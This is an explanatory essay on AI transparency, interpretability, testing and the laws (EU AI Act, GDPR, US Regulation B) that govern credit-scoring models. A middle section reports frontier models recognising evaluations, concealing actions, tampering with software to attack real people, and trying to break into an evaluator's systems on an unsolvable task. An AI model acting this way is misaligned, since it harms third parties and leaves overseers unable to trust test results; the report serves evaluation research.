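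Many people who use open models don't seem to mind these gaps. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, along with 2,270 comments, on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. Some members, called purists in the paper, wanted to apply the traditional meaning of "open source" strictly but disagreed about what it was. One camp demanded the weights, code and data, so that anyone could rebuild the model. Another thought inference code alone was enough, because software licences had never required every accompanying file to be open.

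The pragmatists judged a release by what they could do with it. They wanted to keep private data on their own machines, adapt models and avoid unannounced updates that broke their work. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless", since hardly anyone could afford to retrain it, and valued the weights far more.

In Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, run with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. When asked about the challenges of open models, 27% named the cost of computing and 17% named insufficient documentation or learning resources. The published list of challenges does not include missing training data, so the survey cannot show how many developers consider this a problem.

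The pragmatists' test is a sensible way to choose a model, and it overlaps with transparency when the task is to examine the model. But the forum's members are mostly enthusiasts and practitioners who have the skill and hardware to use what they download. Most refused applicants lack both and would need an expert's help to use even a complete release.

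## Is interpretability needed, or is testing enough?

If a lender uses a complex model such as boosted trees, even an expert with a complete release may be unable to explain a refusal. The usual argument for interpretability starts from this problem. It holds that openness only gives people information, while transparency also requires them to understand it, so a system that nobody can understand is not transparent, however much its owner publishes.

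That follows from the definition of transparency. But the definition doesn't imply that people must understand the model's inner workings, because tests of how often the model is wrong, and for whom, might give them all the information they need. Whether interpretability is necessary depends on what such tests miss.

### What is there to understand?

A developer can understand one aspect of a system and not another. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2019) distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data used.

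Anyone who has read the lender's formula has functional transparency. But the code might treat monthly incomes as annual ones, and only someone who understood the code would notice. Even correct code gives a wrong score if a clerk enters a debt of €10,000 as €100,000, which lowers the applicant's score by 720 points. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS, the program that scores defendants, uses more than 130 factors. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, nearly three in four defendants will have at least one error in their file.

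Creel argues that one form of transparency doesn't guarantee the others. If a small neural network is open to inspection, a developer can trace every calculation behind one output and still not know what general rule the network has learned.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asks what would make a model understandable and finds three different answers in the literature:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculations in a reasonable time.
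- **Decomposability:** each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** a person understands the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

The loan formula meets all three. A weighted sum of 5,000 inputs is not simulatable, although a reader could look up any one weight. If its inputs were artificial quantities, such as the logarithm of debt divided by the average income in the street, it would not be decomposable either. Lipton therefore denies that weighted sums and decision trees are interpretable by nature, and thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limited the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

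Readable weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age. If it doesn't, vaccination may appear to raise the risk simply because many vaccinated people are old.

Lipton suggests that people ask for interpretability when a model's score on test data leaves out something that matters when the model is used. A medical project from the 1990s shows how this can happen.

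### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

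Another of the models was a set of rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, which is medically absurd. The pattern in the data was real, though, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

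The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they feared the networks had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women had also survived because they received more aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

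Accuracy on held-out data, the records that developers keep back from training, would not have exposed the problem. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and that 20% would die at home. (These numbers are invented.) A model that predicts 5% is exactly right about the held-out patients, and a model corrected to predict 20% looks worse. Training and testing both concern

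P(death | the patient's condition, usual care)

but the decision to send a patient home depends on

P(death | the patient's condition, care at home)

Developers cannot estimate the second probability from records of asthma patients who went to intensive care. More held-out data of the same kind would only make their estimate of the first more precise.

A lender could make the same mistake. If its loan officers had always required self-employed applicants to find a guarantor, those borrowers would have repaid unusually often, and a model trained on the records would score them highly. The lender would discover the error only after approving self-employed applicants without guarantors.

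The researchers could have caught the asthma rule with a different kind of test, by giving a network two patients who differed only in asthma and comparing the predicted risks. But someone would have had to think of asthma first, and the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused describes each patient by 46 features. Reading the rules didn't require that guess, but it did require medical knowledge, because the rule contained nothing about intensive care. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, draws on a distinction between seeing how a model operates and seeing what it represents, and a reader can do the first without the second.

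For their own study, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer glass-box model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few more for pairs of inputs. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, and the researchers suspect these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care too. An expert can delete or redraw any of the model's curves.

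The model needs this repair before it guides treatment, but not for every use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care.

### Rudin's case for glass-box models

Rudin wants developers to use glass-box models, which need no separate explanation, for high-stakes decisions such as parole or medical treatment, instead of building a complex model and explaining it afterwards. A post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

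Rudin calls it a myth that complex models are more accurate when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as incomes or past arrests. Her best-known example is a model with three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

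The COMPAS example shows that a secret model can be no better than a simple one, which is a good reason not to buy the secret one, but it doesn't compare simple models with complex ones. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning algorithm, and that it would probably be interpretable if its maker published it. Her other example does compare simple and complex models. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and explain it, but one team submitted a glass-box model instead. According to Rudin, who was on that team, the glass-box and black-box models performed equally well.

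Caruana and colleagues' results also support Rudin's argument, provided that developers choose the right glass-box model. The researchers predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, as well as pneumonia deaths.

| Model | Type | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Glass-box | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Sum of curves, with pairs | Glass-box | 0.858 | 0.783 |
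| Random forest (many trees averaged) | Complex | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | Complex | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The sum of curves was the most accurate on the first task and practically tied with boosted trees on the second. Logistic regression came last on both, so a developer who tried no other readable model might wrongly conclude that readable models must be less accurate. But the sum of curves is harder to read than a points formula. The pneumonia version has 56 components, and few doctors could keep them all in mind, so it is decomposable in Lipton's sense but hardly simulatable.

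Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate glass-box models to exist. Many different models may be almost equally accurate on a finite set of records. If this group is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can read. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis. Even if it is true, the readable model may be difficult to find, because searching for the best short list of rules is a hard computing problem and many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models.

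The claim is weakest for images, sound and text, where individual inputs such as pixels or words mean little on their own. Rudin accepts that complex networks have a large advantage in recognising images, but she points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photo with typical heads and feathers from the training images. These are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. Nobody has built a glass-box model that can do what a large language model does. A lender following Rudin's advice could still use a language model to extract figures from applicants' letters, then use a points formula to make the decision.

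Rudin's milder policy proposal would settle many of these disputes case by case. Anyone who introduces a black box would have to report how accurate glass-box methods are on the same task. If the lender's boosted trees predicted repayment no better than its formula, the lender would struggle to justify using them.

### The case for relying on tests

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) defends the use of opaque models in medicine. He points out that doctors already rely on treatments that work for unknown reasons. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, it can matter more to verify that something works than to explain how.

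This is a good reason not to reject an accurate model just because it is opaque. But it also sets a high standard for testing. A drug trial gives the drug to some patients and not to others, which measures its effect, whereas a test on held-out records only checks predictions against what happened under the old treatment. The pneumonia networks did well on held-out records. A trial that sent asthma patients home might have revealed the fault only through their deaths, while reading the rules revealed it without harming anyone.

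In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning and that people usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Krishnan thinks they should pursue those purposes directly, since there may be other ways to achieve them. For example, the journalists who investigated COMPAS checked for discrimination by comparing error rates for Black and white defendants.

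Their investigation also shows a limit of this approach. Rudin criticises the journalists for inferring, from a simple model they had fitted to the scores, that COMPAS depended on race. The scores might depend only on age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. The outcomes were enough to show that the errors fell unequally, but not which information the calculation used. Krishnan's advice works best when people can state their purpose precisely and measure whether they have achieved it. It is less useful for finding faults that nobody has thought of, such as the asthma rule.

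John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect that machines are held to a higher standard of transparency than people. People are often opaque too, and a loan officer's stated reason for a refusal may not be the real one. Zerilli and colleagues think that machines should give the kind of reasons people give one another, and that regulators ask too much when they demand an account of a model's internal architecture. Lipton agrees that people have none of his three kinds of transparency, but he is warier of trusting reasons because they sound plausible. He mentions university admissions, where praise for "leadership" has sometimes disguised racial discrimination, and warns against building machines that do the same.

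The charge of a double standard is fair when a regulator accepts a loan officer's word but expects a lender to account for every weight in a neural network. There are still reasons to ask more of a model. One model may decide every application in a town and repeat the same mistake each time, whereas loan officers make different mistakes and can correct each other. Meeting the higher standard also requires little sacrifice wherever a glass-box model performs as well as an opaque one.

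Some defenders of interpretability appeal to practical results instead. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build an interpretable one. A less accurate model that doctors use could save more lives than a more accurate one they ignore. Only studies of doctors can establish how often this happens.

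### When a model may recognise the test

Tests can sometimes support strong claims about how often a model fails. Suppose a developer tries a model on 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no errors. A model that failed on one application in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing this test, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000. This reasoning assumes that later applications resemble the tested ones and that the model treats them in the same way.

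The first assumption often fails. Rudin describes a neural network for X-ray images that had learned to look for the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Such a network can do well in tests at one hospital and badly at another with different equipment.

The second assumption is safe for a loan formula or boosted trees, which compute the same score whether or not anyone is testing them, but it cannot be relied on for the most advanced language models. In about 29% of Anthropic's main behavioural tests of a model called Mythos Preview, the model's internal activity showed signs that it recognised it was being tested, although its written reasoning did not mention this.

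A model could recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so this figure alone doesn't show that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. But when Anthropic suppressed the signals, the model scored somewhat worse on measures of good behaviour. A 2025 experiment on OpenAI models, summarised in *AI safety at the frontier*, measured a similar effect. The researchers edited the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions, in which the model conceals what it is doing, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A developer who relied on the unedited 13.2% could have underestimated the problem by almost half.

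A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, was evaluating Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tampered with software to try to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

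A good score can also be misleading simply because the model cheated. UK AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's test systems. If it had succeeded, a careless evaluator might have recorded the result as skill at the intended task.

Evaluators can look for these problems in a model's written reasoning, but a model may be aware of a test without writing anything about it, as Apollo Research warns and the tests of Mythos Preview suggest. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026, the technical report behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Tools that examine a model's internal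 activity may detect what the text leaves out, but they are still imperfect. For these models, testing alone is not enough, but interpretability may not yet make up for what testing misses.

### Which purposes need interpretability?

Testing is enough to measure how often a model is wrong, compare its errors between groups, or choose the more accurate of two models, provided the tests resemble actual use and the model behaves normally during them. An insurer can rely on the unrepaired pneumonia model on the basis of such tests. A refused applicant can learn from a few queries that repaying €2,500 would get them approved.

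Correcting a known fault doesn't strictly require interpretability either. Once the researchers knew about the asthma rule, they could have retrained the networks without asthma as an input, then compared predictions for patients with and without the condition.

For other purposes, a list of the model's inputs is enough. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who had the list would know to consider the seriousness of the crime separately. Deciding how much it should change the score also requires some understanding of how the inputs affect the score.

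Interpretability is necessary when someone needs the actual reason for a decision. An applicant from South who wants to contest a refusal as based on postcode needs to know whether the model used postcode, and a plausible reason that fits the result is not enough. A post-hoc explanation may be enough, but only if it is faithful to what the model computed.

The search for unsuspected faults is less clear-cut. A careful trial might have exposed the asthma rule eventually, but interpretability was the only method in this example that didn't depend on someone guessing the fault in advance or on patients coming to harm. The case for requiring interpretability is therefore strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and weakest where a developer can try a model with little risk, watch the results and withdraw it.

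## What do laws and standards require?

A law that requires "transparency" may impose any of three duties. For example, a lender that uses a model to score loan applications may have to disclose facts about the model, such as where the loan records came from, make its output usable by the people who operate it, such as loan officers, or explain a decision to the applicant. Fulfilling one duty doesn't fulfil the others. The lender could send a regulator a complete record of its model even if its loan officers misread the scores and it gave no reasons to the applicants it refused.

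The EU's AI Act contains all three. It places most duties on providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both. The Act's strictest requirements apply to uses it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, lists credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, even when a credit agency calculates the score and another company makes the decision. It is debatable whether a formula as simple as the lender's counts as an AI system under the Act, but boosted trees very probably do.

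The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For uses such as credit scoring, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect six days before that date (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit assessment, employment and other stand-alone uses (National Law Review), and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

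### Disclosing facts about a system

*Article 11*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider must also describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them, and must include signed and dated test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

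The lender must therefore describe the 10,000 loan records and their main characteristics. The documentation goes to national authorities and the bodies that certify products. Article 11 does not give refused applicants the right to read it.

The European Commission's *Article 53* covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build on. Its duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and different audiences get different information:

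- The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request technical documentation about training, testing and evaluation results.
- Companies that build on the model get enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, which follows an official template.

The provider also needs a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify, they must use a free licence and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They don't have to publish the training code or describe the data in detail, so a model can qualify for the exemption without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

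A lender that fine-tunes Llama to assess applications would not automatically take on the duties of a general-purpose model's provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that fine-tuning brings those duties only in exceptional cases. The lender's scoring system would still be high-risk, so it would need its own documentation under Article 11.

The Commission could not penalise breaches of Article 53 for the first year. Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that penalties would start on 2 August 2026, and that models already on the market before August 2025 had until 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 92, its evaluators can ask for access to the model, including the source code.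 The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those of auditors invited by AI companies, but they don't cover the lender's own scoring model, which national authorities supervise.

Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, providers have also had to design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI. The lender's chatbot must therefore identify itself as a machine, though it need not disclose how the lender scores loans.

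Two California disclosure laws took effect in January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. The summary includes who supplied or owns the data, roughly how many data points it contains, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release a new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, although they may redact trade secrets. Neither law covers the loan model, and neither requires a developer to explain why a model gives a particular answer.

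### Making output usable by the people who operate a system

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This does not require the model itself to be interpretable. Suppose the instructions for a lender's scoring model state that 85% (an invented figure) of past borrowers with scores near 380 repaid their loans. A loan officer can then interpret a score of 380 correctly without knowing how the model arrived at it.

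Article 13 mostly requires written information. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. Whether regulators accept this argument may depend on how the deployer uses the output.

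The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to detect anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

If a clerk enters a debt of €10,000 as €100,000, the applicant's score falls from 380 to −340. An officer who sees only "refused" has no reason to suspect an error. One who sees −340 probably does, and one who sees that the recorded debt took 800 points off the score can find the error at once. Article 14 doesn't specify which of these displays is enough. It mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account. Officers also need to understand what they are shown, and the Act covers staff knowledge in a separate duty on AI literacy.

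In the United States, the nearest equivalent for banks is guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators replaced the main document, SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) emphasises fitting model risk management to each bank's size and risks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, includes two checks in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that assess whether a model is conceptually sound and compare its output with what actually happened.

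A check for conceptual soundness might have caught the asthma rule, which a comparison with outcomes would have missed. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the same principles apply to models a bank buys, so the bank should understand the model and not rely only on the vendor's assurances. Understanding the model is difficult if the vendor keeps its formula secret.

However, the guidance is weak. The OCC expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks will not face "supervisory criticism" for ignoring it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the ground that they are new and changing quickly. These are the models whose workings banks are least likely to understand. The regulators do plan to ask for comments on how banks use them.

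### Explaining a decision to the person affected

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does.

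A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

An expert advising the Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she was assigned for each factor, and the ranges within which different data was assigned the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

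The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, but a company can't avoid the duty by saying its system is complicated. The Court added that it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, and left that judgment to the court in Vienna.

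The lender could give the refused applicant from South this kind of explanation in two sentences: "We used your income, debt and postcode. We would have approved your loan if you had earned €4,000 more, owed €2,500 less or lived in North." This is more useful to most people than the formula.

Such explanations can also mislead by omission. If the lender mentioned only the €2,500 of debt, its statement would be true, but the applicant would not learn that the postcode counted. The ruling seems to forbid this, since people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. But an applicant who receives an incomplete explanation can't tell that anything is missing.

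Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose. The same procedure applies when the information contains other people's data. The applicant may still never see the lender's formula and may have to rely on the authority's or court's assessment of it.

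The GDPR right applies to decisions made "solely" by automated means, but courts read this broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A lender whose officers seriously consider each application and often depart from the score might still fall outside the rule.

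The AI Act partly fills this gap. *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even if a human made the final decision. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, which is one reason AlgoSoc, in an opinion article, expects it to have limited practical effect.

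It is unclear how much "main elements" covers. The lender might explain that its officer followed the score, which was 20 points too low. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, and this explanation would not, because it doesn't mention the postcode. BEUC is a consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, so regulators may read the article more narrowly. The Act excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so an applicant stopped by the lender's fraud filter would have to rely on the GDPR.

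The starting date is uncertain too. Lawmakers postponed some provisions but not Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then.

For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required American lenders that refuse credit to state their specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the principal reasons but sets no fixed number. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender may not say only that an applicant's score was too low. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant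 had lived at their address too briefly.

To find the principal reasons, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with those of people who only just qualified. Suppose that those people have an average income of €36,000 and an average debt of €12,000, and that all of them live in North. The refused applicant from South does better than they do on income and debt, and worse only on postcode:

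| Factor | Refused applicant | People who just qualified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 200 | 180 | +20 |
| Debt | −80 | −96 | +16 |
| Postcode | −40 | 20 | −60 |

The reason is the postcode. But the CFPB's commentary also lets lenders compare an applicant with the average of all applicants. If the average applicant has €55,000 of income and €10,000 of debt, and nearly everyone lives in North, this applicant falls 75 points behind on income and about 60 on postcode, so income becomes the first reason. Even with a glass-box model, the "principal" reason depends partly on which comparison the lender chooses.

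In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that lenders could not use complex algorithms if they could not then give specific and accurate reasons. A 2023 circular, reproduced by Compliance Alliance, warned that reasons which are too broad or vague break the law. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among the 67 documents. The withdrawals removed the agency's explicit statement about algorithms, but Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons.

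Someone refused because of a postcode could once argue under Regulation B that the lender's rule fell unfairly on a protected group, such as an ethnic minority concentrated in South, even if the lender intended no discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the CFPB removed this ground, effective 21 July 2026. The applicant is still entitled to learn the reason but has fewer ways to challenge it, which is the situation Ananny and Crawford warned about.

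### How standards define the terms

Laws rarely define terms such as "meaningful" or "sufficiently transparent". Several voluntary standards give more detail, though they don't use the terms in the same way.

Under the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it did so and what the output means to the user. This definition of interpretability is closer to interpreting output, as in Article 13, than to the usual sense of understanding a model's workings. A contract that requires "interpretability" should therefore specify which meaning applies.

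Two international documents from 2025 cover different parts of the subject. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that people might need about an AI system, including its context, models and datasets. It is mainly useful for meeting the duty to disclose, because developers can use it as a checklist. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes explainability and interpretability methods that suit the aims of different groups. Neither specifies how much explanation the lender must give a refused applicant.

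IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, comes closest to a measure of transparency. It defines levels from 0 to 5, separately for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. For users, a manual with examples is enough for a low level. A higher level requires a way for users to get an explanation of why the system has just done something, and the next level requires a way to find out what it would do in another situation. The lender could meet the last requirement with an online calculator that shows how a different income or debt would change the score. The calculator would also give applicants much of the information that the Court of Justice suggested might be enough.

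Following these standards doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act. Only European "harmonised" standards, which the EU lists in its Official Journal, create a legal presumption that a provider has met the duties they cover.

### Which duties need an interpretable model?

The lender can meet all these duties with the points formula by writing down what it knows and reading off the points. If it used boosted trees with a hundred inputs, it would find some of the duties much harder to meet.

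| Duty | What the lender would need with boosted trees |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 11) | Development records and test results, plus an estimate of how much each input matters |
| Usable output (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Instructions, error rates and known limits, and possibly a tool that helps officers spot faulty scores |
| Meaningful information (GDPR) | A list of the data used, and an account of how they affected the result |
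| Main elements of a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | A description of the score's role, and probably the main factors behind it |
| Principal reasons (US Regulation B) | A method that identifies the factors that counted most against the applicant |

Meeting the duty to disclose depends far more on keeping records than on having an interpretable model. One exception is Annex IV's requirement to document the relevance of different parameters, which the lender could probably meet by ranking the inputs by overall importance. Instructions and tests are also enough for most of what loan officers need to do, though not always for spotting a faulty score.

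Interpretability matters most for explaining individual decisions. A lender can do part of this with queries alone, by rerunning the model with less debt or another postcode and reporting which changes would have led to approval. These statements are accurate, but with a hundred inputs the lender must choose which changes to try and which to mention. A US refusal notice requires a ranking of the factors that counted against the applicant. Queries don't directly supply this ranking, so the lender would have to get it from a post-hoc explanation.

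None of these laws sets a minimum for how faithful such an explanation must be to the model. The GDPR ruling requires the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the lender's real reasons, but neither provides a test for choosing between two explanation methods that name different factors.

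## How can interpretability be written as a requirement that can be checked?

The law sets no minimum standard for an explanation, so a lender must decide what counts as good enough. It would normally set this standard in the specification it gives its developers or the contract it signs with a supplier. Writing such documents is part of requirements engineering, which involves finding out what people need from a system, recording it, and checking whether the system provides it.

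### Why "the model shall be interpretable" is too vague

Engineers distinguish functional requirements, which describe what a system does, from non-functional ones, which describe qualities such as speed, security and interpretability. "The system shall return a score for every complete application" is functional, and a tester can check it by submitting applications. A tester can also check a non-functional requirement if it includes a measure, as when "fast" becomes "within two seconds". "The model shall be interpretable" includes no measure, so if a developer said that the loan formula met it and a loan officer who can't read formulas disagreed, a tester couldn't use the requirement to decide who was right.

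Practitioners interviewed for *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (2021) had standard measures for accuracy but found explainability and fairness hard to measure. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) lists ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement, based on earlier research, interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. For example, the requirement should have only one possible meaning, cover a single aspect, and come with a test that shows whether the system meets it. One requirement that failed, drafted with the help of a language model, said that a mathematics app should explain its interface to make it "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear, or how to tell whether they had worked.

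A well-written requirement can still be wrong. The practitioners ranked correctness among the most important properties, but Obaidi and colleagues left it off their list because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement matches what people need. Asking people isn't fully reliable either, since they tend to say yes when offered an explanation, without considering the drawbacks. Starting from a task that someone has to do is safer.

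### Who needs the explanation, and for what?

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) argues that a system is explainable only to a particular group and with respect to a particular thing. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) builds on this idea with a definition that works as a template, in which the writer of a requirement fills in what needs explaining, to whom, in what context and for what goal. The lender might require that a refusal be explained to the refused applicant, in the refusal letter, so that the applicant can decide whether to contest it.

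Leue and colleagues also want explanations to be provably correct and to measurably improve understanding. Proof is realistic for the points formula, because anyone can add up the points. If the explanation for boosted trees comes from a simpler approximation that is sometimes wrong, the lender would have to set a maximum error rate for the approximation instead of requiring proof.

The lender could identify the groups using the six roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which includes a loan application among its examples.

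| Role | At the lender | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Developers and the company that owns the system | How to improve it |
| Operators | Staff who enter applications and pass on the results | Whether they entered the right information, and what the output means |
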